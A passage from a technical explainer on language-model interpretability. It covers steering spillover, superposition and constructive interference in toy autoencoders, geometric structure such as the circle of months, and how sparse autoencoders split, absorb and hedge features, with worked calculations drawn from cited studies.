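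The theory also helps to explain why Claude 3 Sonnet kept its knowledge at moderate strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured general damage by cross-entropy, which rises when a model predicts ordinary text less well. Near zero, the increase is proportional to the square of the strength:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ a² × (average variance of M)

The probabilities of individual words, by contrast, change in direct proportion to the steering strength when it is small. Halving a small strength therefore cuts the general damage to a quarter, but only halves the intended effect and the spillover. Weaker steering protects a model's abilities, but it doesn't reduce the spillover relative to the intended effect, and in the example above the spillover becomes relatively larger.

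At very high strengths, the added vector outweighs everything else in the residual stream, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. Even then, some of the most likely words don't match the target concept. Steering towards lying brought up "thieves" and "truth", and steering towards optimism brought up "religious". Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse vectors made from differences of averages and leave SAE features to future work.

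### When steering favours the likelier answer

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Yu, Li and colleagues doubt that many steering vectors represent the intended concept at all. They define an answer basin as all the continuations that lead a model to the same answer, such as different solutions of a sum that end in the same number. The basin's mass is the total probability of those continuations. They hypothesize that directions supposed to represent correctness, safety or social bias mainly reflect which answer the model already gives a higher probability. If so, steering along such a direction would strengthen the model's existing preference, whether or not it is correct.

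To test this, they steered Gemma-3-4B-PT on questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a safety benchmark. They averaged the difference between the model's activations on correct and wrong answers, and added the resulting vector at small strengths. Steering gave the larger boost to whichever answer the model already favoured. When that was the wrong answer, the effect on the concept reversed, even though the vector and the definition of a correct answer had not changed.

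The way the vector was built made this striking result more likely. It was built only from questions on which the model already favoured the correct answer, so the examples could not separate being correct from being the likelier answer. A vector built from a balanced set of questions might behave differently. The steering test also covers only one model and two sets of questions.

The evidence from probes is broader, covering two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 3 models. Yu and colleagues trained one kind of probe to recognise correct answers on questions where the correct answer was more likely, and another kind on questions where it was less likely. They used both to choose answers to new questions from BBQ, SafetyBench and a science test, and compared them with a baseline that chose answers by the average log-probability of their words. In all twelve combinations of model and test, the first kind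 of probe did better than the baseline and the second did worse.

The result was less clear for mathematics problems. When a small Qwen model worked through them step by step, a probe trained on questions where the correct answer was less likely still picked a correct answer 71 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the other probe. So the probes seem to pick up some information about correctness as well as likelihood.

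The hypothesis could explain some apparent spillover on multiple-choice tests. If a steering direction weakens whichever answer a model prefers, its answers will move towards an even split on every topic. In Anthropic's study, the political neutrality feature raised anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 per cent, as such a drift would. The pro-life feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. If their share started at about 25 per cent, as it did before the left-wing feature reduced it, it would also have ended close to an even split. The model might then have lost its usual preference on immigration without adopting the opposite one.

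The other cases are harder to explain as a general strengthening or weakening of preferences. MAIRA-2 had ruled out a pleural effusion before steering, and steering reversed that preference. Kozlowski and colleagues found that a word's shift on one scale depended on that scale's cosine with another, which a general change in preference strength wouldn't produce. Yu and colleagues tested vectors made from correct and wrong answers, which may behave differently from SAE features.

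Researchers could use Anthropic's questions to test how the pro-life feature affects answers about immigration. They would sort the immigration questions by the answer the unsteered model preferred, then strengthen the feature. If the feature makes the model more hostile to immigration, anti-immigration answers should become more likely in both groups. If it only weakens existing preferences, those answers should become less likely where the model had favoured them.

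## An autoencoder trained on word lists: why related concepts end up close

The experiments so far measured how close related concepts lie and how far steering one of them moves another. They don't explain why training would put related concepts close together. If anything, the original theory of superposition seems to predict the opposite.

*Toy Models of Superposition* studied autoencoders small enough to draw. Each one squeezed d made-up features into m dimensions, with m smaller than d, and then tried to rebuild them. Every feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. If f is the list of feature values and the columns wᵢ of a matrix W are the features' directions, the model computes

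f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

When features were active often, the model gave the m most important ones perpendicular directions and gave the rest none. When features were rarely active, superposition appeared. Two features in one dimension pointed in opposite directions, and five in two dimensions formed a pentagon.

This arrangement causes little error because the ReLU removes the negative reading that an active feature causes on one pointing the opposite way. A negative offset b lets the ReLU remove small positive readings too. This leaves a packing problem, which *Toy Models of Superposition* compares to finding the best arrangement of electric charges that repel each other on a sphere.

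This theory doesn't explain why particular features would be neighbours. The made-up features are independent and interchangeable, so swapping the directions of any two would work just as well. If real concepts were like this, the Golden Gate Bridge feature would be no more likely to lie near the Alcatraz feature than near one for Python brackets.

The same study also tested correlated features, and most of the results still don't look like clusters. Features that were always active together became perpendicular when there was enough room. They ended up side by side only when there wasn't, and merged into one direction when there was even less. Features that were never active together ended up opposite each other, which would put Monday and Tuesday at opposite ends of a line.

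Mendel (2024), in *sae feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argued that the superposition hypothesis is incomplete because a feature's position carries information beyond being almost perpendicular to the others. A commenter on the post replied that a full table of the correlations between features would nearly fix their positions. This is true if the table contains the overlaps between directions, which determine the whole arrangement except for its rotation. But the values of those overlaps would still need explaining.

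### Ten thousand words through a narrow bottleneck

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, kept the toy autoencoder but replaced the made-up features with real words. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, removed very common words such as prepositions, and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. Each training example covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has one entry per vocabulary word, which is 1 if the word occurs anywhere in that stretch and 0 if it doesn't. The examples therefore don't record word order or repetition.

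The autoencoder trained on about 1.6 million of these lists, with 180,000 for validation. The true features are known because they are the words. This is an advantage over a real language model, where researchers using an SAE have to guess whether a feature corresponds to anything the model uses.

The autoencoder has to rebuild all 10,000 entries from m numbers, for example 200. For a single word i, the equation above becomes

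f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ), with the sum over all j other than i

The first term is the signal from word i itself. The sum is the interference from the other words in the list, each of which contributes in proportion to its overlap with word i. If the words that contribute most are the ones that usually accompany word i, their contribution is evidence that word i is present. For example, a word with a squared length of 0.3 supplies only 0.3 of the required 1, and the words that usually accompany it can supply the other 0.7. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference, whereas the older theory treats interference as noise that has to be kept small or filtered out.

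### Two words in one dimension

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "December" and "Christmas", the bottleneck has one dimension, and there is no offset. If both words have a weight of 1/√2, each word's squared length is 0.5, and so is their overlap.

| Words in the list | "December" rebuilt as | "Christmas" rebuilt as | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 |
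| Only "December" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only "Christmas" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both words occur, the interference between them brings each up to full strength in the autoencoder's output. When only one occurs, the autoencoder reconstructs it at half strength and also outputs the absent word at half strength, which is a false positive.

The older theory's solution would give the words weights of 1 and −1. The autoencoder then reconstructs either word alone perfectly, because the ReLU sets the other word's output of −1 to zero. But when both words occur, they cancel, and the squared error is 2. Sharing a direction therefore gives a smaller total error if lists with both words are more than a quarter as common as lists with just one. This threshold corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 0.2, the measure used earlier to score co-activation.

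Sharing a direction also reduces the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for the shared direction and 2 for the opposite ones. This matters because language models are usually trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights.

The drawback is that the bottleneck contains the same number whichever word occurred, so no decoder could distinguish a list with only "December" from a list with only "Christmas". *Toy Models of Superposition* found the same merged direction, (a + b)/√2, for correlated pairs under tight compression.

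Words can share dimensions without this confusion if there are enough of both. Imagine that "concerto" always occurs with either "violin" or "cello", and that none of the three words occurs in any other combination. Two dimensions are enough for all three:

- violin: (1/√6, 1/√2)
- cello: (1/√6, −1/√2)
- concerto: (2/√6, 0)

Each word's vector has a squared length of 2/3. "Concerto" has an overlap of 1/3 with each instrument, and the instruments have an overlap of −1/3 with each other. For a list with "violin" and "concerto", the autoencoder rebuilds "violin" as 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, "concerto" as 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, and "cello" as 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Every entry is exact even before the ReLU is applied.

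This works because the lists contain three words but vary in only two independent ways, so the data have rank 2. Whenever the rank is at most m, WᵀW can be a projection that leaves every possible list unchanged. The interference on word i is then (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ, which is the missing part of the signal if the word is present and zero if it is absent.

The sum of all squared weights is the trace of WᵀW. In the low-rank solution, WᵀW is a projection, and the trace of a projection equals the number of dimensions it projects onto, so the squared weight norm is m. In the filtering solution, each represented feature must have a length of about 1 for its signal to survive unaided, so the squared norm is about d. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the squared norm is 200 for the low-rank solution and about 10,000 for the filtering solution, an average squared length per word of 0.02 and about 1.

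Real text doesn't have that low a rank, but the argument still partly applies because lists about the same topic, such as football, share many words. Where the approximation fails, the rebuilt list has small errors, including false positives for absent words. The ReLU and a negative offset can remove some of these, so the two mechanisms can operate together.

### Clusters, Christmas and a circle of months

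Prieto and colleagues first tried 12 artificial features arranged in a ring, so that each was most likely to be active together with its neighbours. They kept the network and data the same and changed only the number of dimensions in the bottleneck. With fewer than six, the trained directions reproduced the ring, placing neighbours close together. With six to ten, the features formed opposite pairs, as in the older theory, and with 12 they became perpendicular.

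They then trained on the Wikipedia lists and mapped the word directions with UMAP, a method designed to flatten many dimensions into two while keeping neighbours together. At m = 200, the words formed distinct clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. Within a cluster of scientific words, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology each had its own area. The clusters were weaker at m = 800 but reappeared when they added weight decay.

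The clusters came back, as the argument about weights predicts, and this is good evidence for that argument. The clusters themselves are harder to assess, because readers have to judge them by eye from coloured maps. Two other flattening methods gave similar pictures, but the team reported no score for how tightly related words group together.

The clearest evidence that interference helps is that the autoencoder reconstructs some words better in real lists than on their own. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the autoencoder outputs only 0.2 for it. Related words such as "December" and "day" bring the output closer to the correct value of 1, and interference improved the result in 81 per cent of the validation lists that contained "Christmas". The autoencoder barely reconstructs "Beatles" or the band members' surnames when they occur alone, but in real lists it explains more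 than half of the variance in whether they are present. When related words occur without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative offset largely prevent a false positive.

Cancellation can also prevent false positives, as the months show. In Wikipedia, January occurs more often with December and February than with August. At m = 1,000, the autoencoder's directions for the months form a circle in calendar order when plotted along the two dimensions in which they vary most. The raw data form a circle too when plotted this way, so the autoencoder has preserved an existing pattern. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" point towards the months they occur with, so a list that names only December raises the output for "Christmas". Naming all twelve months, as a table of rainfall might, has almost no effect on that output, because twelve directions spaced evenly around a circle sum to zero.

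To show that the months depend on this kind of sharing, the team trained a decoder without a ReLU, which recovered the months almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). No two months were perpendicular. But a linear decoder would also recover a word that had its own dimension apart from a slight overlap with other words. The test shows that the months can be recovered without the ReLU, but not how much interference helps to recover them.

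The same doubt applies to the counts for the whole vocabulary. In a model with m = 800, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words at an R² threshold of 0.5, and another 4,073 words needed the ReLU. Frequent words are the most likely to have a dimension almost to themselves. More than 5,000 words are in neither group, presumably because the autoencoder didn't reconstruct them well enough with or without the ReLU.

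Even words that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, formed clusters by meaning. The autoencoder placed a rare word in the right region by using the directions of words that appeared with it, but did not learn to tell it apart from them. If language models do the same, a direction that seems to represent a specific concept may mostly represent what that concept shares with its neighbours. Steering along that direction would then bring up the neighbouring concepts too.

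Different words also lose their structure at different bottleneck widths. As the bottleneck widened, the months became almost perpendicular to one another while the first ten Roman numerals were still in order. The team repeated the main experiments on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using word lists built from ten records each. They again found clusters and a circle of calendar words, though the circle is identified as months in the text and as weekdays in the caption.

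### When position stands for a quantity

Some networks arrange concepts in circles or maps even though the concepts occur together no more often than chance. Prieto and colleagues explain these cases by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A value-coding feature records a quantity that a linear probe can read off, such as a city's longitude. Presence-coding features end up close together because of correlations in the data and a lack of room. With value-coding features, two items are close because their values are similar.

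The team demonstrated value-coding with two small networks. One learned to add numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. The other learned the compass direction between pairs of large US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so no two cities appeared together more often than any other two. A linear probe trained on some of the cities' vectors still predicted the coordinates of the rest, with an R² of 0.98.

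The city network used these coordinates. It normally chose the right direction 98 per cent of the time. Keeping only the directions that represent the coordinates left its accuracy at 93 per cent, while removing only those directions reduced it to 22 per cent. For addition, the corresponding accuracies were 94 per cent and 3 per cent.

Steering should affect the two kinds of feature differently. Strengthening a presence-coding feature produces more of the same concept, plus whatever overlaps with it. Increasing a quantity such as a city's longitude moves the city east, and if it moves far enough, the network will treat it as a different place. The apparent spillover onto a neighbouring city would then be the intended change in longitude.

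Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by checking whether an arrangement matches the way its members occur together. This works for their city network because they had removed all such correlations from its data. It is less useful for a language model, because texts mention nearby places together and a model may also compute with locations. A map of cities inside the model would match the co-occurrences either way.

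### A circle without the months' own co-occurrences

A competing explanation reaches the same circle without constructive interference. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, started from older word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word purely from which words appear near each other. With enough dimensions, the inner product of two words' vectors approximates

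M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. M is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance. Related words have overlapping vectors because the model learns this overlap.

The circle follows from a symmetry in M. If M depends only on how many months apart two months are, each row of the twelve-month table is a shifted copy of the row above. The main patterns in such a table are always sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair completes one cycle per year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Faster waves add ripples, which may explain the slight wave that Prieto and colleagues saw in the third dimension of their months.

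Karkada and colleagues then erased every entry that paired one month with another from a table for 25,000 words of Wikipedia. They built 1,000-dimensional vectors from the rest and plotted the months, leaving out May because of its other meaning. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the overlaps between their vectors nearly matched the erased values. The table still held this information in the entries that paired months with other words. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

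Two words can therefore have similar directions because they appear with the same other words, even if they never occur together. The concerto example also shows this if the bottleneck shrinks to one dimension and the three words are rare enough for the offset to stay near zero. The best linear solution then has weights of 1/√6 for each instrument and 2/√6 for "concerto". "Violin" and "cello" now have the same direction, although no list contains both. The second dimension had let them separate, with a cosine of −0.5. This effect of compression could be why an SAE feature often has close neighbours that never fire on the same token.

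In both accounts, co-occurrence shapes the directions, but they differ on whether the overlap has to be useful. Word2vec doesn't rebuild a list or use a ReLU, yet it also produces the circle, so the circle alone isn't evidence for constructive interference. The dependence of "Christmas" and "Beatles" on other words and the effect of weight decay are better evidence.

The symmetry argument also makes predictions for other subjects. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended it from shifts along a line or circle to other kinds of symmetry. They recovered the month circle from just 17 million words of Wikipedia. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the learned ones, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, the cosine similarity was 0.98.

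The value was only 0.55 for stars and other celestial objects in four astronomy books, but Storan and colleagues calculate that a much higher value could not be expected from such a small sample. They also found the predicted spherical pattern in five of the seven language models they examined.

### From word lists to a language model

Unlike these models, a language model is trained to predict the next token, and nothing in its training directly rewards it for being able to list the words it has read. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer on Wikipedia and again found clusters and a circle of months, but its task was to list, at every position, the words that had appeared so far. The experiment shows that the transformer design doesn't prevent such clusters, but not that predicting the next token produces them.

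Separate evidence comes from work on next-token prediction. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) uses the statistics of the training text to show that contexts followed by similar sets of words get similar vectors, even if the words' frequencies differ. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that word vectors trained this way form clusters by meaning. On this account, a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge and one about Alcatraz would have similar vectors because similar words can follow them, such as "ferry", "bay" and "tourists", and neither concept would need to help rebuild the other.

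Karkada and colleagues give the most direct comparison with real language models. The curves they derived from co-occurrence match a large language model's internal vectors for months and historical years, and the agreement for US states is also good. But language models also use context, which fixed word vectors can't. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle of months became rounder from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that co-occurrence counts don't explain this.

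It is hard to say how much constructive interference a language model has, because some of the conditions that favour it are present and others may not be. Compression is probably tight enough. A model with a million concepts and 4,096 dimensions would have 244 concepts per dimension, compared with 50 for the word lists at m = 200. Weight decay, another favourable condition, is also common.

Each word list covers 20 lines or paragraphs, in which dozens of words on the same subject can support one another, whereas a language model has a separate vector for every token. When Prieto and colleagues put more text into each list, the data came closer to low rank and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the autoencoder's output, so shorter spans should weaken the effect. However, a token's vector also contains information about the preceding text, so features for the topic could still be active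 together and reinforce each other.

The autoencoder also uses the same vector wᵢ to write a word into the bottleneck and to read it out. Any overlap that helps with reading therefore causes spillover during steering. Strengthening "December" also raises "Christmas", even if the text has nothing to do with Christmas. The later layers of a language model could filter out such an overlap. Prieto and colleagues didn't steer any of their models, and they list autoencoders with separate reading and writing weights as future work.

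Their results nevertheless offer a possible mechanism for why features in Claude 3 Sonnet have to be clamped above their normal maximum. Templeton and colleagues suspected that this is because the features that usually activate with them are inactive. Suppose "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.5 and an offset of −0.3, which would give the observed output of 0.2 when it occurs alone. To raise that output to 1 without any related words, an experimenter would have to set the input for "Christmas" to 2.6, though the input never exceeds 1 in the data. The input for "Beatles", which the autoencoder barely registers on its own, would probably have to be higher still.

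## San Francisco, coffee and tennis: how an SAE divides one topic into many features

Unlike the word-list autoencoder, a language model doesn't come with a list of its features. How finely an SAE divides a topic depends heavily on the size of its dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of three sizes on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

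In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) called this feature splitting. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer transformer. The SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a code that writes computer data as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third, which puzzled the team at first, fired on strings that decode into readable text.

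Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has a much larger set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a small SAE covers each cluster with a few broader features. The features of a small SAE would then summarize those of a larger one, but only roughly, because features can merge as well as split as the SAE gets larger.

### Why larger dictionaries have narrower features

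Suppose that every passage about San Francisco produces an activation with two perpendicular parts. One part has length 3 and is the same for all such passages. The other has length 1 and depends on which of ten places the passage is about, with a different perpendicular direction for each place. An SAE could represent a passage about the bridge in three ways:

| Features active | Squared error left | Total activity |
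|---|---|---|
| A general San Francisco feature | 1 | 3 |
| The general feature, plus one for what is special about the bridge | 0 | 4 |
| A single feature for the bridge in San Francisco | 0 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |

If the dictionary has only one entry for the city, the general feature is the best choice, because it covers most of the activation for all ten places. If it has ten entries, ten narrow features are better. They leave no error and have a smaller penalty than pairs of general and specific features. They are also better than the general feature alone unless λ, the weight of the penalty, is above about 6.

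Any two of these narrow features have a cosine of 0.9, because the shared part makes up 9 of the 10 units of squared length in each. Each feature fires only on passages about its own place. The model in this example has eleven perpendicular directions, while the SAE has ten that are close to one another. Splitting can therefore produce a cluster of features that have similar directions but never fire together.

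### How common a concept has to be

A narrow feature reduces the SAE's error only on the tokens where it fires, so training lowers the total error most by assigning features to common concepts. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 names from each category. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase containing each name, took the five most active features, and had a person judge from their labels whether any was specifically about that concept.

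In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that ever fire). The smallest dictionary has about 1 million live features, so its threshold is a little under one occurrence per million tokens. The largest has about 12 million, which makes its threshold about a twelfth of that. Templeton and colleagues infer that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

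The researchers counted occurrences by searching for each element's name as a separate word, which inflates the count for names such as "lead" that are also ordinary words. A more basic problem is that the SAEs were trained on text much like Claude's own training data, so the experiment can't show whether a rare concept lacks a feature because it was rare in the model's training data or because it was rare in the SAE's. One could find out by training two SAEs on the same model with different texts, one rich in rare elements.

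A concept without its own feature may still be present in the SAE's reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

Dictionary size affects what counts as spillover. The smallest dictionary has a feature for monuments and popular tourist attractions, 1M/887839, which fires on the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel. If an experimenter steered with this feature, text about the Eiffel Tower would be an intended effect, but it would be spillover if they steered with the largest dictionary's Golden Gate Bridge feature.

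### Five features for coffee

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the feature labels. More than 150 of the labels mention coffee, and five of those are for features in layer 18.

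To test whether the five labels describe real differences, the team wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured how strongly every feature responded. Only two of the five lists drew the strongest response from the feature they were written for. One was the list for the café feature, which included "barista" and "latte art". Ronge and colleagues conclude that the labels don't distinguish the features. The test may be too harsh, since some of the phrases, such as "espresso diplomacy", would rarely appear in ordinary text.

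Steering showed the differences between the features more clearly. The team prompted the model with "My favorite drink is", which it normally completes with a margarita, and added each feature's direction at several strengths.

| Feature's label, shortened | Strength 2 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | coffee | coffee | coffee |
| Coffee-related experiences | coffee | coffee | coffee |
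| Cafés and coffee culture | coffee | coffee | coffee, then chai latte |
| Coffee's cultural significance | margarita | coffee, then tea | a "dark roast" that turns into a tea |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | margarita | cold water | wine and beer |

The first three features behave so similarly that they could well be the result of splitting. Confirming this would require checking whether a smaller SAE for the same layer has a single coffee feature that activates on the same texts.

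The last feature in the table has a misleading label. It fires on what follows "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. It seems to mark the place where a text names something to drink. If so, steering with it should produce water, wine and beer, though the label makes them look like spillover.

Tea is harder to classify. The cultural-significance feature may also cover tea, or its direction may overlap with a tea feature's direction. At strength 5, the model also brought up tea after mentioning its morning coffee, and people often mention the two together. None of the published examples is about tea without coffee, so they don't show whether the feature fires on tea in ordinary text.

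### Coffins, mornings and tennis

A feature in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee", but it fires on the token "coff", which occurs in "coffins" and in the run-together word "coffeeshop". It did not fire on the coffee terms in a passage about a barista, because Llama normally has a single token for "coffee". When the team steered against this feature with a sentence about five people at a funeral, the model wrote that they lowered the "casket", where it had written "coffin" before. Changing the word while keeping the meaning fits a feature for the letters "coff" better than one for coffee.

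This label is wrong because the feature is both broader and narrower than its name suggests. The feature's depth may be part of the reason, since layer 29 is close to the output, where the model must select a particular token. But a feature in layer 18 with a label about Morocco also fires on "morsel" and "morals". Strengthening it changed the model's example of a North African country from Algeria to Morocco. In another prompt, it made the model write "morning" repeatedly, which the label alone doesn't explain.

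Sometimes a feature is broader than its label. For example, o4-mini described one feature as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but the feature also activates on exposure in photography. Steering against it made the model explain camera settings without using the word "exposure".

Steering with the only layer 16 feature with a label about tennis gave a more puzzling result. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. At strength 1, it answered soccer and then mentioned basketball, but not tennis. At strength 2, it answered tennis and praised Serena Williams and Roger Federer, then listed golf, swimming, skiing, football and basketball as other sports it enjoyed. Ronge and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

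The order could be genuine spillover, by the mechanism that Taimeskhanov and colleagues described for related words. Suppose baseball starts at a probability of 60 per cent, soccer at 37 and tennis at 3, and each unit of steering strength raises their logits by 0, 1 and 3 respectively. At strength 1, soccer leads with 46 per cent. At strength 2, tennis leads with 78 per cent. Soccer takes the lead first because it needs a much smaller push than tennis does. This explanation requires the steering direction to favour soccer over baseball, which is possible, but nobody has measured it here.

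The feature might also respond to several sports, most strongly to tennis, in which case its label is too narrow. Measuring its activation on soccer passages that never mention tennis would show whether this is true.

Chance could also explain the soccer answer. The team generated one 70-token continuation for each setting, with some randomness in word choice. Even without steering, the published continuations about the margarita diverge by the second sentence. The list of sports at strength 2 needs no special explanation either, because the model had just begun a sentence about the other sports it liked to play. Measuring the probabilities of "soccer", "baseball" and "tennis" as the next word at each strength would avoid both problems.

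Another of the study's features shows the reverse order. Its label is about coffee's effects on health, and at strength 5 it made coffee the favourite drink. At 6 and 8, the model named hot tea before coffee. The grammar was beginning to break down at 8, so naming tea first may be an early sign of general damage. All these cases come from a deliberate search for problems, so they don't show how common such features are.

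### "Starts with S" is silent on "short"

A feature can have a correct label and still not fire everywhere it should. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied features for the first letters of words, where the right answer is easy to check. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for that particular word fires instead.

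The model can still identify the first letter of "short". The team removed one feature at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. They then subtracted the direction of a linear probe for words beginning with S from the "short" feature. Removing the remainder had no significant effect, so the feature must have been supplying the first letter as well as the word.

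Feature absorption may have caused the losses in the "yellow shovel" experiment. The word "short" always begins with S, so an SAE with a "short" feature and a general "starts with S" feature would have to activate both on that word. It can use one fewer activation by including the "starts with S" direction in the "short" feature and leaving the general feature inactive. The general feature's decoder direction stays the same, but its encoder learns not to activate the feature on "short". This may be one reason other researchers found that encoders and decoders match less well for features with close neighbours.

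Not all splitting has this flaw. Another Gemma SAE has one feature for words that start with a lower-case "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L", and together they cover the letter well. With absorption, the general feature remains but has gaps that its label doesn't reveal. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it included only cases in which the general feature didn't activate at all and a single other feature clearly took its place.

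To isolate the cause, they trained an SAE on four artificial features with perpendicular directions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could fire only when another did, the dependent feature's decoder direction became a mixture of both.

If a specific feature's direction is an equal mixture of its own concept and a general one it absorbs, its cosine with the general feature is 0.71, as with "red circle" and "red". Two specific features that absorb the same general one in this way have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. An SAE can therefore give two otherwise unrelated concepts similar directions when both imply a third.

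The overlap was smaller in Gemma, where the "short" feature's cosine with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the general feature's. But the "short" feature fired on the word "short" about five times as strongly as the general feature normally does, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S". A feature with a small cosine can therefore contribute a lot if it activates strongly. Steering could have the same effect, because it often uses strengths well above the normal range.

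If the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has absorbed "San Francisco" in this way, clamping it would add the representation of the city directly, and later layers would not need to infer it. To test this, researchers could look for a general San Francisco feature that does not activate on the words "Golden Gate Bridge".

### What a small dictionary mixes in

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but makes features mix concepts that occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single feature on data with two perpendicular concepts. The first concept was active 25 per cent of the time, and the second was active only in a fifth of those cases. The SAE's feature should have represented the first concept alone, but it also contained the second, at about a quarter of the strength.

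The mixture reduces the average error. Let both concepts have length 1 and leave out the SAE's constant term. The errors are then as follows:

| Input | How often | Squared error with a pure feature | Squared error with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept alone | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Both concepts | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

By making a slight error on the common case, the SAE does much better on the rare one. The calculated best mixture for these frequencies has a ratio of 0.24 between the two concepts, which agrees with the quarter found in training. The researchers call this effect "feature hedging". Steering with such a feature at strength 10 would add about 2.3 along the second concept's direction, even though the two concepts are perpendicular in the model.

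When the concepts fired independently, the SAE's feature represented only the first concept. When they tended not to fire together, the feature contained a negative amount of the second concept, so strengthening the feature would suppress that concept. A stronger sparsity penalty prevented the mixing only in some cases where the concepts were positively correlated but neither implied the other. When the concepts were merely correlated, an SAE with enough features to represent both recovered them correctly, so correlation alone doesn't force an SAE to distort its directions.

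The words "December" and "Christmas" shared a direction in the autoencoder for much the same reason, but that autoencoder was itself the model under study, whereas here the sharing occurs in the SAE, a tool for studying models.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, the team added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training it. If an old feature contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, that part should move out of the old one. They measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift along random directions. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2b with between 128 and 65,536 features, hedging was far more severe in the smaller ones, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer, but it never reached zero. The tennis feature might therefore contain part of the concept of soccer because its SAE is too small, although Ronge and colleagues' examples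 can't show this.

### Taking features apart and nesting them

If an SAE builds combined directions, it should be possible to separate them. Chanin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The last part looks like a first-letter feature that the "Einstein" feature had absorbed.

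Suppose that the Einstein feature contained only these parts, in equal amounts, and that a Heisenberg feature contained "German", "physicist" and "starts with H" in equal amounts. If the parts were perpendicular, the two features would have a cosine of 2/3. The Einstein feature would also have a cosine of 0.58 with "German", so steering with it would push the model towards "German". It would be odd to call this a side effect, because "German" would be part of the feature. Levinson's training penalty was meant to prevent such mixtures by discouraging directions that a smaller SAE could rebuild.

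Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address absorption during training. They treat the first few features as a small SAE, a longer list that includes them as a larger one, and so on. Every list has to reconstruct the activation on its own:

loss = Σₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λ Sₘ)

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, Sₘ is their sparsity penalty, and the sum runs over the chosen list lengths. Suppose that "starts with S" is in the shortest list and "short" appears only in a longer one. The shortest list has no feature for the word "short", so "starts with S" has to fire to help represent it, even though the longer list has a more specific feature.

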